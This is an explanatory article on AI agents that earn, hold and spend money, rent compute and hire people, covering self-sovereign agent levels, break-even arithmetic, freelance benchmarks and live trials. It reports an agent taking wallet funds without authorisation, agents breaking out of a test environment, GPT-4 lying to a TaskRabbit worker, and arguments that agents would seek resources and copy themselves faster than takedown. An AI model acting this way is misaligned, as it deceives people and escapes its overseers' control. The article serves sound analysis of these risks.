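# AI agents that acquire money and compute: selection for resource-seeking, hiring through freelance platforms, and safeguards

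## What does it mean for an AI agent to acquire money and compute?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, taking many actions towards a goal with little human input. Some agents can now hold funds, pay for the computing they run on, sell work on freelance websites and hire people there. An agent might therefore be able to cover its own costs and need no person or company to keep it running. Some writers on AI think such agents are inevitable, while others doubt that an agent needs its own money at all. They disagree partly because they use the same words for quite different arrangements.

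### Why an agent costs money to run

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes what is still the usual design for an AI agent. An ordinary program, called the scaffolding, sends the model a text that states a goal and lists the available actions. The model writes the next action. The scaffolding carries it out, for instance by running a command or loading a web page, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back. The loop repeats until the model returns an answer or someone halts it.

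Each turn of the loop requires a paid call to the model. These calls cost more as the job goes on, because the text sent to the model includes the history so far, and longer texts cost more to process. Failed runs cost money too. One of the 2023 test runs, an attempt at a phishing email, took more than a hundred actions and failed. The agent's running cost includes these model calls, servers, paid tools and the fees on any payments the agent makes. Compute means processing power, which people rent as servers or buy as model calls. The operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent running and is responsible for it, normally pays the bill.

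Running another copy of most software costs almost nothing. Dean W. Ball, who writes on AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out in *On the Loose* (2026) that large language models are a rare exception because every extra copy needs compute, which needs energy, which needs money. Ball considers this the only limit inherent to the technology that stops agents from copying themselves endlessly, and people would have to build most of the others.

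### Wallets and freelance platforms

A wallet is software that holds the cryptographic keys to digital money, and whoever has the keys can spend the money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) observes that agents lack the legal identity that ordinary banking requires, but that a cryptocurrency network checks only the key. Some sellers of model calls and server time accept cryptocurrency, so an agent could in principle spend its income on compute without a bank account.

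Payment companies use the same word for something much more limited. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI announced a product that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details. The user still approves every purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent receives a one-time card after a person approves the request. Both companies intend to give agents more freedom. Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent can buy without asking. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI also expects users to delegate more over time.

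A freelance platform is a website such as Upwork where clients post jobs, workers bid for them and the site handles payment. An agent could bid for a job, deliver code or a design and collect the fee, or it could act as the client and pay a person to do a job. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a site where agents can already hire people for tasks in the physical world.

### Three situations that people confuse

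In the most ordinary case, an agent spends a budget that its operator gave it. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard video in which the maker of a snack bar gives her agent $400 for a social media campaign. The agent pays for the advertising, images, music and script, and the campaign ends if the money runs out.

Roberts estimates that the campaign would once have taken hours of the owner's time and now takes minutes. Businesses also see a use for payments too small for a person to bother with, such as 27 cents for a piece of data. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports that x402, an open protocol that lets software pay software, has handled about 109.6 million transactions since May 2025, worth roughly $15 million in total, or about 14 cents each. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a count by the analysis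 firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million agent payments on a single blockchain, but with payments this small, even that many may not add up to much money.

A business may also want agents that can pay without wanting them to own money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that it is a mistake to assume a company's agents will need their own funds, since the company can let them draw on its funds. This seems right for the snack maker's campaign and for most of what businesses currently want from agents.

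The case is less clear-cut when an agent seeks extra resources to finish a task. A coding agent might use up its allowance of model calls with half the program unwritten. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy more model calls by themselves, within limits that the user sets. That would be convenient, but an agent can also seek resources without permission. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. It failed to get free ones, so it used a wallet that already held some. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the tokens had little real-world value, so "robbed" is a strong word. Even so, the model had no authorisation to collect or spend them.

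Whether an agent has permission to take resources is a separate question from how much it takes. The model took tokens without permission, but it took them to pay fees that the test required. The resource-seeking that worries safety researchers is a tendency to obtain more money, compute, access or labour than the assigned task requires. An agent could show that tendency without breaking any rules, by asking for a bigger budget every time.

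A self-funding agent runs on its own income. For example, an agent might design posters, sell them online, collect the payments in its wallet and pay for its own model calls and server. A drawing in Qu and colleagues' paper shows such an agent earning $5 and paying 75 cents in running costs, though these figures are only illustrative. Withdrawing the budget stops the snack maker's agent, but the poster agent has no budget to withdraw and may carry on after its operator loses interest or disappears. It may also stay fully under its operator's control, since the operator could run it as a small business and switch off the server at any time.

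### From autonomous replication to self-sovereign agents

Researchers were thinking about agents that earn money well before payment companies built products for them. Kinniment and colleagues worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and in 2023 they defined what they called autonomous replication and adaptation. Kinniment and colleagues count a system as capable of it to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

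- earn an income, whether from honest freelance jobs or from crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into more compute;
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

They deliberately left out the ability to steal the weights or escape from the developer, because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if the weights had leaked or been stolen.

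The test results published with this definition are too old to describe agents in 2026. The team built four agents on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude and gave them twelve tasks that it considered easier than full replication. The agents completed only the easiest, such as finding a password in a file system. None produced a usable Bitcoin wallet, though one created a wallet and then got stuck in a loop trying to work out how to access its credentials. The team warned at the time that its tests could not rule out success by the next generation of agents.

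They also measured ability almost entirely, rather than inclination. When a model refused a task, the human overseers edited out the refusal. The instructions for the simplest agent stated that its ultimate goal was "to gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible". If that agent had gathered resources, this would have shown that it could follow the instruction, not that it tended to seek resources on its own.

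Developers and governments have taken up the concern that AI agents could self-replicate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tests for self-replication, that past safety policies of both OpenAI and Anthropic tracked it, and that frontier agents have attempted it in controlled tests. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence "Speculative" because the two studies on autonomous replication conflicted. Their rating describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't estimate how likely self-replication is. It is also little guide to models released since then.

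The term "self-sovereign" comes from cryptocurrency. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, applied it to agents that own the private keys to their wallets and run on tamper-resistant systems. Qu and colleagues broadened the term and defined it more precisely with four properties. A self-sovereign agent works without real-time human oversight (operational independence). It can acquire, manage and spend enough resources to keep itself running without a fixed sponsor (resource autonomy). It can move or copy itself between hosts, so that no single party can easily shut it down (persistence). It can also change its behaviour and tools as conditions change (adaptive capability).

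Hardly anyone expects all four to appear at once, and the authors arrange them as a ladder with four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks, while a sponsor supplies the accounts, compute and money | End the process or revoke its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold and spend funds, with expected income that at least covers running cost | Shut down the server or account it depends on |
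| 3. Replicating | Rent new servers, transfer its keys and memory to them, and resume work there | Remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its strategies, tools and code, test the changes and put them to use | Action by many parties, since no single one controls it |

The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for control. If an agent runs on only one server, whoever runs that server can turn it off, however much money the agent has. At level 3, new working copies have to start faster than defenders remove existing ones, a condition Qu and colleagues write as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. If defenders take down ten copies a day and twelve new ones start, the agent keeps running even though most individual copies do not last.

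Qu and colleagues assume that the developer of a self-sovereign agent sets its top-level goal, such as steady revenue or long-term survival, and that the agent changes only its methods, so an agent can meet the definition without having a will of its own. The developer may also continue to profit. Copies of the agent could share one wallet with the developer or pay part of their surplus into it as a kind of tax. Qu and colleagues expect these arrangements to come before fully independent wallets because they give developers a reason to build such agents. Partial examples already exist, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, but they are far from level 4. Qu and colleagues note that most such systems depend on a single source of income, typically the launch of a joke currency, which makes them vulnerable to changes in platform policy.

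"Self-sovereign" and "rogue" mean different things. Ball illustrates the difference with an incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and got into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's knowledge or approval. Those agents were rogue but not self-sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines and someone there could have shut them down. A self-sovereign agent that sold honest work and obeyed the law would not be rogue. Ball thinks that today's best systems may already have the abilities that Qu and colleagues list, and that self-sovereign agents are coming whatever anyone does. That forecast is more confident than the evidence so far supports.

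### Two reasons to expect resource-seeking

An agent that can acquire resources will not necessarily acquire more than its task requires. One reason to expect that it might is instrumental convergence, an argument developed by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. More money and compute improve an agent's chance of reaching almost any goal, from curing a disease to selling posters, and being switched off ends that chance. An agent that pursues its goal consistently enough therefore has reason to gather resources, keep itself running and fend off anyone who would interfere. Uuk and colleagues describe the thesis similarly, and Ball adds that it requires no consciousness, only a long-term objective that the loss of money or compute would frustrate. The argument is weaker for short, bounded jobs, because an agent with an afternoon's work and $400 to spend gains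 little by hoarding. It also assumes that the goal does not already include staying within the budget and stopping on request, which developers try to train into their models.

The other reason is selection, which doesn't require instrumental reasoning. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), among agents that copy themselves and adapt, the copies that make money more efficiently or better evade detection will displace the rest. An agent could descend from such copies without ever planning to get rich. An overseer might catch instrumental reasoning in an agent's written plans, but selection would show up in which agents are still running a year later, and each agent's plans might look entirely innocent.

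## Can an agent earn enough to pay for its own compute?

Selection can favour agents that make money only if some agents already do. So far, no trial with published figures seems to show an agent covering its running costs for months without help. But the best models can now finish many freelance projects to a professional standard, and a few agents have sold things to strangers, so the answer is less certain than it was a year ago.

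### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues write the condition for a self-funding agent as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the revenue that the agent can expect on average over some period, such as a week. The terms on the right divide up its running cost over the same period:

- C_inf is inference, the cost of running the model itself, either through paid calls or on rented processors.
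- C_tool is the cost of outside tools, such as a paid data service.
- C_cloud is the cost of servers and storage.
- C_tx is the cost of transactions, by which Qu and colleagues mean the fees on cryptocurrency payments.
- C_retry is what the agent wastes on failures and repeated attempts.

The formula has no term for the commission that a freelance platform keeps, so R should mean the money that actually reaches the agent.

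Suppose an agent wins a $40 job to build a web page with an email sign-up form. It spends $30 on model calls, including those wasted on bugs. If the client pays, the agent makes $10. If the client rejects the page, it loses $30. If clients accept a share q of such jobs, the agent makes an average of 40q − 30 dollars per job. It therefore breaks even at q = 0.75, when clients accept three in four jobs.

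The best score so far on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, is 41.3%. An agent with that acceptance rate would take in an average of $16.52 per job, for a net loss of about $13.50. The rate is only illustrative, because most of the index's projects are far bigger than a sign-up page and its scores don't record what clients paid for.

The break-even share is cost divided by price, so it changes quickly when either one does. If the model calls for the same page cost $10, the agent would need only one client in four to accept, and an acceptance rate of 41.3% would earn it about $6.50 a job. Small extra costs raise the break-even share. If the platform kept 10% of the fee, the agent in the original example would need 83% of clients to accept. If it also had to send ten bids to win each job, at 50 cents a bid, it would need 97%.

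An agent that breaks even on average may still have to stop running. An agent that starts with $50 and has an acceptance rate of 80% makes an average of $2 a job. But if the first client rejects the page, the agent has $20 left and cannot afford a second attempt, so it has a one-in-five chance of stopping after a single job. Qu and colleagues therefore expect an agent to keep reserves, and someone has to provide the initial reserves.

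### How an agent pays its bills

Most agents never handle the money for their model calls, because the operator pays by card. The operator can enforce a budget by subtracting the price of each call from a balance and halting the agent when the balance reaches zero. An agent whose operator pays the bills could still be self-funding if its sales covered them.

Payment protocols let the agent's software do more of this itself. With x402, a server responds to a request with a price, and the agent's software pays from a wallet and repeats the request. This suits services that charge about a cent per use, where the fixed fee on a card payment could exceed the price. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced, gives the seller a signed record of what the user has authorised the agent to buy. An agent using either protocol may still be spending its operator's money.

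Qu and colleagues name two companies that sell model calls for cryptocurrency, OpenRouter and AI/ML API. Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source project for building self-funding agents, relies on a hosting service called Conway Cloud. Agents can use it to rent servers, call leading models and register web domains, paying in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar. Conway Research advertises that agents can do this without a human account.

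That helps agents spend money more than it helps them earn it, because the places where an agent might find customers mostly expect a person. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents kept running into phone verification, unstable logins and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs), and the researchers had to create the agents' accounts themselves. Even Conway's software includes a command for the creator to top up an agent's balance, since a new wallet is empty.

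### Finishing freelance projects

The case that AI agents could soon earn a living rests largely on one test, the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) designed to measure how much real freelance work agents can do. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development, data analysis and video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 each. The projects came from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

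An agent attempts each project from start to finish. Human evaluators then compare its work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where the evaluators consider the agent's work at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as work that a paying client would accept.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. The Decoder reported that by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, about double Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the new model at its high effort setting, against 17.9% to 21.3% for the other models scored in the comparison. Qu and colleagues had cited the 2.5% figure in April 2026 as evidence that agents struggle to produce economic value, but that evidence was out of date within months.

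The larger projects also leave more room for costs than the $40 web page. At an average price of $600, a success rate of 41.3% would bring in about $248 per attempt, so an agent could spend that much on each attempt and break even. This assumes that the projects an agent gets right pay as much on average as the ones it gets wrong, which may well be false if the cheaper projects are also easier. It also assumes that clients would keep paying what they pay for human work.

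The automation rate leaves out what the agent spent. Qu and colleagues say researchers lack good tests of revenue and running cost together, and they seem to have had trouble deciding what the existing tests imply. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they say that agents can earn enough to cover their costs on a range of tasks. In the April version, they instead say there is limited evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods. Both statements could be true, because an agent can make a profit on the tasks it does well and still fail to cover its costs over time.

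*CoffeeBench* (2026) comes closer to testing a business. A model runs a simulated coffee roaster for 90 days, trading with other firms, and tries to maximise net income. The accounts include the cost of coffee, daily expenses, spoilage and interest on late payments, but not the cost of the model's API calls, which the benchmark reports separately. A model's simulated profit could therefore be smaller than the real cost of running it.

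### Why a finished project is not yet a business

Projects in the Remote Labor Index leave out much of a freelancer's work, because someone has already decided what they want, described it and agreed to pay for it. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that progress on them should go along with real usefulness. They also noted that the tasks are well-defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do whole digital professions.

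A working freelancer has to find and persuade clients, interpret vague requests and deal with changes of mind. Failure also has worse consequences for a freelancer than in the index, where it lowers a score. On a platform, a bad result may lead to a refund and a poor review, which makes the next job harder to win. An agent that disappointed nearly six clients in ten might soon have no clients.

The index could also be too harsh. A client who pays $40 may be happy with something that falls short of professional work. And a freelancer can choose jobs, whereas the index scores an agent on all 240 projects. An agent that took on only the kinds of work it usually gets right would have an acceptance rate well above its average, and might already pass 75% in some narrow line of work. To do that, it would need to know which work it does well and have enough clients who want that work.

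### What agents have earned so far

In an early attempt in 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop for its staff, but the shop did not make money. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the experiment, reports that the agent gave away goods, including a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff, the agent announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Models have improved so much since then that the experiment is now mostly useful as a guide to what kinds of mistakes to look for.

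OpenLife is a better guide, because Masumori and colleagues published a detailed report and kept the agents' budget logs. The six agents ran on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and had long-term memory and web access. The researchers gave them no task and designed them around keeping themselves running. The starting balance was $600. Each model call reduced it, and running out counted as death.

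No agent earned enough to keep running before the money ran out. From 9 May 2026, the researchers kept the agents running with an allowance of $15 a day. In late April, they had removed a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. The agents became much more active on their own initiative after that, though other changes may have contributed. The extra activity did not earn enough to cover its cost.

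An agent named sami made the first sale in mid-June, on about the 85th day, when a stranger paid $5 for a short book it had compiled from its essays. The researchers describe this as the first income any agent earned outside an assigned task.

Sami reported its costs in its own posts, though nobody seems to have audited them. In a post from its fourth day, sami said each startup cost 73 cents. It had started fourteen times that day, so it had spent $10.22, about half its daily budget, on startups alone. The agent in the worked example would need to complete one $40 job a day, and have the client accept it, just to cover that expense.

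The later posts give conflicting costs. In *What $15 a Day Buys You*, samiopenlife put its costs at $870 after 58 days, but in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, only three weeks later, it put them at $2,370. The totals differ because the first post counts $15 for every day and the second counts $30. Neither matches the paper, in which the starting balance and later allowance would add up to roughly $1,100 by then. Both posts report $50 from a client for building a bot, which the paper does not mention. Whichever figures are right, sami's income covered only about 2% to 6% of its costs.

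According to the 79-day post, one publishing site banned sami's account and another suspended it. A marketplace for agents rejected every bid, and a second marketplace produced no jobs. Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the outside world, which gives agents almost no way to earn, and partly to the agents themselves. They found that a model that can competently solve a problem it is given is "markedly weaker" at finding problems whose solution would help it survive, an ability the Remote Labor Index does not test.

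According to the researchers' report, which covers the trial through mid-June, none of the six agents supported itself, and sami relied on the allowance. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* says instead that sami supported itself while the other five ran out of money and shut down. Enterprise DNA warned readers that its account came from a single thread on X.

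#### Automaton

Conway Research released Automaton in February 2026 and advertised it as the first AI able to "earn its own existence". A person installs the software, names the agent and writes its first instructions. The software then creates a wallet and starts the agent.

The agent's balance determines which model it uses and how much it does. With plenty of credit, it uses a leading model. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops nonessential tasks. At the critical stage, it makes as few model calls as possible while looking for any source of revenue, and at zero it stops. The danger is that the agent gets a weaker model just when it most needs a good idea. A weaker model may lower q as well as cost, so switching could leave the agent worse off.

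A successful automaton can start another by renting a new server, putting money in the new agent's wallet and writing its first instructions. Each new agent must then earn enough to pay for its own compute. The software's rules require agents to work honestly and to accept being shut down rather than cause harm, but the rules alone don't show whether agents will follow them when money runs short.

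Conway Research's description of the project contains no earnings figures. Each automaton registers an identity on a blockchain, but a registration shows only that someone started a copy of the software. SourcePulse's *automaton* counted 4,524 stars about three months after the project began, but developers give stars to projects that interest them, so the count is little better as evidence of earnings. The agents buy their compute from Conway Cloud, which can take in money from agents that never earn any, as long as their creators keep adding funds.

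#### Build or Die

Build or Die turned the same idea into a kind of public contest. For $3 a month, a user could give an agent a goal, a deposit, and its own server, wallet, browser and email address. The agent ran until the deposit was gone. The site's first season is now offline.

Build or Die's *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets* describes an agent called theking, whose user told it to dominate the leaderboard. On its third day it launched a data service at one cent a call. By day 26 it had ten partnerships and 49 paid calls from other agents on the site, which would have earned it 49 cents at that price. Build or Die's *Live Bots* listed 14 running agents that had handled a total of 324 calls. At theking's price, those calls would have earned $3.24, or about one month's fee for one agent, though some services may have charged more and others were free.

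A group of agents needs customers outside the group to pay for its own compute. When one agent on the site buys from another, it spends money that some user deposited. The sale raises the seller's balance and lowers the buyer's by the same amount, while both keep paying for compute. Agents that trade only with each other will therefore run out of money as a group, however much they trade.

Most of the site's agents eventually stopped. Raven reported in a launch post, *build or die*, that 13 of the first 23 had stopped, including one that spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week. Build or Die's *The Graveyard* later listed 66. Not all of these were business failures, because users switched some of them off. Of the first twenty in the list, six are labeled "budget exhausted" and five "user killed". One that a user killed had just received its first call, and another seems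 to have been a test that wrote the date to a file every five minutes. But one agent spent $2.61 building a site meant to pay people five dollars each for watching ads, and several agents reported no revenue in their final messages.

#### Income that looks better than it is

The most impressive sales figures come from an operator's post on Indie Hackers, a forum for people who run small online businesses. The post, *I gave my AI agent $50*, describes an agent that set out to buy its own computer and reached its target in seven days, with $880.30 from 26 sales. The agent built a website, wrote the sales copy and created a product priced at $12 or more.

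There is no particular reason to doubt the operator's figures, and if they are right, the revenue is real. But one customer paid $185, more than a fifth of the total, for a product with a minimum price of $12, which looks more like support for an entertaining project than an ordinary purchase. That kind of appeal works best for the first few agents that try it. The operator solved CAPTCHAs, uploaded files, approved posts before they went out and promoted the project on Reddit. The break-even condition leaves out this unpaid work, and the profit might disappear if it were included.

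Other claims leave out costs altogether. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, but their source is a LinkedIn post by the person who built it. Agents that launch joke currencies can bring in far more than any of the sums above. Buyers of such a currency are usually betting that its price will rise, so the income is weak evidence that anyone wants the agent's work, but it can still pay for servers.

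### Would competition push pay down to running cost?

Ball suspects, in Hyperdimensional, that even if agents become good at finding clients, gig work on platforms such as Upwork would pay them very little. So many agents would compete for it that they would bid the price down to "subsistence", just enough to keep running.

If many agents can build the web page for $30 and clients accept 90% of their work, each agent makes an average of $6 on a $40 job. One agent can win more work by charging $39, and another can then charge $38. This can continue until the price falls to about $33 ($30 ÷ 0.9), where expected revenue just covers cost. At that price, an agent with a 75% acceptance rate would lose $5 a job, so competition that leaves the best agents breaking even would drive weaker ones out of business.

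Cheaper compute wouldn't help an agent for long, because rival agents buy the same model calls and get the same saving. Clients can also buy those calls themselves, so an agent that charges $40 for $30 of compute has to provide something for the other $10, such as setting up the job properly or checking the result. Clients may need less of that help as models improve. Some agents also have operators who cover their losses, so they can bid below cost, which makes it harder for other agents to cover their own costs.

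An agent on subsistence pay still meets the break-even condition. It could run for years but would have no money left to fund copies of itself. If Ball is right about pay, honest gig work might support a fairly stable number of agents rather than a rapidly growing one. Ball expects agents to look for better-paid work, some of it criminal, and says it is deeply unclear how large their labour market will become.

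*Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) tested part of the argument on a simulated freelance platform. In each round, an agent chooses either to bid for jobs or to train one of its skills. Clients see its price and its reputation for that type of job, but not its actual skill. The simulation assigns work based on price and reputation, then updates reputations based on the results.

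In one experiment, Chiu and colleagues compared open bidding, in which agents could see the winning prices, with sealed bidding. Agents in the open market undercut each other aggressively and spent less time training, and prices fell below those in the sealed market. The researchers cite earlier work in which open bidding also lowered the pay of human freelancers. This supports Ball's prediction that pay will fall, but it also suggests that a platform could slow the fall by keeping bids private.

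The simulation cannot show that pay would settle at running cost, because its agents have no running cost. Chiu and colleagues list compute among the factors they left out. A simulated agent that wins a job for almost nothing still makes a small profit, whereas a real one might lose $29. Real agents that kept proper accounts would have to stop bidding at some point, but the live trials suggest that many operators would be willing to cover the losses.

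The simulated agents' earnings were also unequal. One agent can take several jobs at once, so those with high reputations captured a large share of the work. Their share was smaller when there were more types of job, since agents could specialise. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, a 2026 version of the study, describes the inequality as far more extreme than among human workers. A few agents with excellent reviews might therefore earn well above subsistence while most earn nothing.

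The study also gives some evidence that an agent can do well by choosing its jobs. Chiu and colleagues instructed some agents to assess their own skills, study their competitors and plan ahead. These agents earned an average of $633.50 in simulated money, compared with $536.80 and $419.40 for agents using the same model with two more ordinary sets of instructions. Assessing their own skills helped most, and the instruction to plan made little or no difference, perhaps because the model planned anyway.

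Chiu and colleagues suspect that prices would fall further if clients could check the work perfectly, because a good reputation would then have no value, but they have not tested this. If they are right, agents would face the most competition in work that clients can often test for correctness, such as programming, which is also one of the things agents do best.

The agents in the live trials mostly failed because hardly anyone wanted to buy from them at any price, so rival bids are not the main obstacle for now. One agent on Build or Die, base-bridge, woke up 950 times before its budget ran out, and according to its final message nobody ever used its service.

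## What changes when an agent can hire people?

The agents in these trials often needed a person to create accounts or solve CAPTCHAs. An agent with money could instead pay a stranger to do this, or to do things that no model can do by itself, such as collecting a parcel. This worries some people because a hired worker may not know who the client is or what the job is for. So far, though, agents seem to have hired very few people.

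### How a hire works

Suppose an agent that sells posters wants someone to paint a lighthouse by hand for a fixed price of $60. On Upwork, the hire would go roughly like this:

1. The client opens an account and adds a way to pay. An agent can fill in the form, but it usually needs its operator's name and bank card, and the platform may not allow automated accounts.
2. The client posts a job with a description and a price. An agent can write this itself.
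3. Freelancers send bids. The client reads them, perhaps interviews a few people, and picks one. An agent can do this too, at least if the interviews take place in writing.
4. The client pays the $60 into escrow, which means that Upwork holds the money while the freelancer works. An agent can do this once its operator has given it access to the card.
5. The freelancer delivers the painting. If the agent only needs a scan, it can check the file. If it ordered a mural for a café wall, it has to rely on photos.
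6. The client approves the work, and Upwork releases the money, minus its fee. If the client doesn't respond within 14 days, Upwork releases the money anyway.

Getting an account is the hardest step for an agent to take alone. The other steps are mostly reading, writing and clicking, and Upwork already offers its human clients an agent, Uma, that does some of this. Uma helps them write job descriptions and conduct interviews, according to *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026). Allwork.Space reports that Uma may eventually find candidates too.

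RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, makes the remaining steps easier because its founders designed it for software clients. An agent can connect to it directly, search for workers by skill, place and price, and book one or post a job that anyone can apply for. RentAHuman tells clients they can choose the worker or let their agent choose. The client sets the task and the proof it wants, such as a photo, and the site holds the payment in escrow until the client approves the proof. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* compares hiring this way to a program calling an outside service, which is about right from the agent's side. A person usually still has to connect the agent to the site and provide the money.

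### What a hired person adds

The most obvious change is that the agent can get physical tasks done, which a better model alone would not allow. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) lists some of the early jobs on RentAHuman, including checking that a shop address exists and finding a thirsty-looking tree to water.

Workers also have skills that the model lacks, but this advantage may not last. Hayden Brown, Upwork's chief executive, told Edgecliffe-Johnson that in the company's 2025 experiments, AI agents alone were "highly incapable" of completing work, and that adding a human freelancer raised completion rates by 70% or more. Remote Labor Index scores show that agents have improved a great deal since then, so the same experiment would probably find a smaller difference today. Some clients on RentAHuman still wanted skilled help. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*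 (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes an account that offered $90 for a 3D modeller to design a robot shell, explaining "I need a body." It received 31 applications. Another account, called "Cursor Agent", posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor. The paper notes that the developer using the editor may not have known about the posts.

People also have legal standing, so they can sign a lease, open a bank account or pass an identity check, which an agent cannot do. Five of the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar studied offered people a few dollars to register with cryptocurrency exchanges or other financial platforms and complete the identity checks. The two researchers classed these as referral fraud, in which the client collects a bonus for each new customer, but the same kind of job could give an agent the use of an account in someone else's name. This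 seems more serious than most errands, because the agent could go on using the account for months after the worker has finished.

Labour is expensive compared with what most agents earn. The median price on RentAHuman was $25 per worker. An agent that spends $30 on model calls to build a $40 web page would lose money if it also paid someone $25 to help. For now, then, an agent that hires people is probably spending its operator's money.

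### The TaskRabbit worker

The first well-known case appeared in the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's March 2023 report on the model's safety testing. Evaluators at the Alignment Research Center, whose team later became METR, had tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In one test it needed to get past a CAPTCHA, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs.

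The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. The evaluators had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

People did much of the work around this exchange. The model could not operate a web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and described the pages to it. After reading the evaluators' longer account, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell concluded that people had given the model far more hints and direction than the system card mentioned. The evaluators also found that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself and acquiring resources on its own.

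The case is therefore poor evidence that an AI model could organise a hire in 2023, but better evidence that it could deceive a worker. OpenAI reported no instruction to lie, and the model made up a lie that satisfied a worker who had guessed it was an AI. Agents can now operate browsers themselves, so they no longer need a researcher to do it for them.

### Agents as clients in 2026

Brown told Edgecliffe-Johnson in March 2026 that agents try to create Upwork accounts and post jobs when someone has asked them to do something they cannot do alone. She called it "a small volume" and gave no figures. When asked whether agents were succeeding in hiring anyone, she said they are "not very good at it today" because they do not understand the work well enough to explain it clearly.

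Brown expects demand from such clients to grow, and Upwork would profit if it did, so her modest account of the present is fairly credible. It may already be out of date, because models have become much better since March at tasks like writing a clear job description.

#### Sign-ups and finished jobs on RentAHuman

RentAHuman has had far more publicity and claims far more workers than its record of finished jobs would suggest. Two days after the launch, the site advertised over 73,000 people, but Futurism could see only 83 profiles. Within two weeks the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. JURIST reports that the platform claimed more than 776,000 by July, and on December 3 its home page showed just over 787,000. If these figures count the same thing, nearly everyone who had joined by December had done so by July. The December page did not show how many jobs had been completed.

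Mehta and Deshkumar provide the best look at the jobs themselves. On February 20, 2026, they downloaded all 303 listings that were publicly visible. The listings had the following status:

| Status | Listings |
|---|---|
| Open | 168 |
| Cancelled | 50 |
| Assigned to a worker | 39 |
| Completed | 37 |
| Partly filled | 9 |

A client can mark a job complete without hiring anyone, so a completed listing is not necessarily a paid job. Only two of the 37 completed listings had a worker recorded, on a site that claimed more than half a million workers. Some clients may have paid people outside the platform, and some assigned jobs may have been completed successfully later.

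The home page at the time advertised 12,049 "total bounties", exactly the number of workers sought in those 303 listings. Some clients wanted hundreds of people for the same small task, such as following a social media account. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job ads, which may also be a count of workers sought rather than separate listings.

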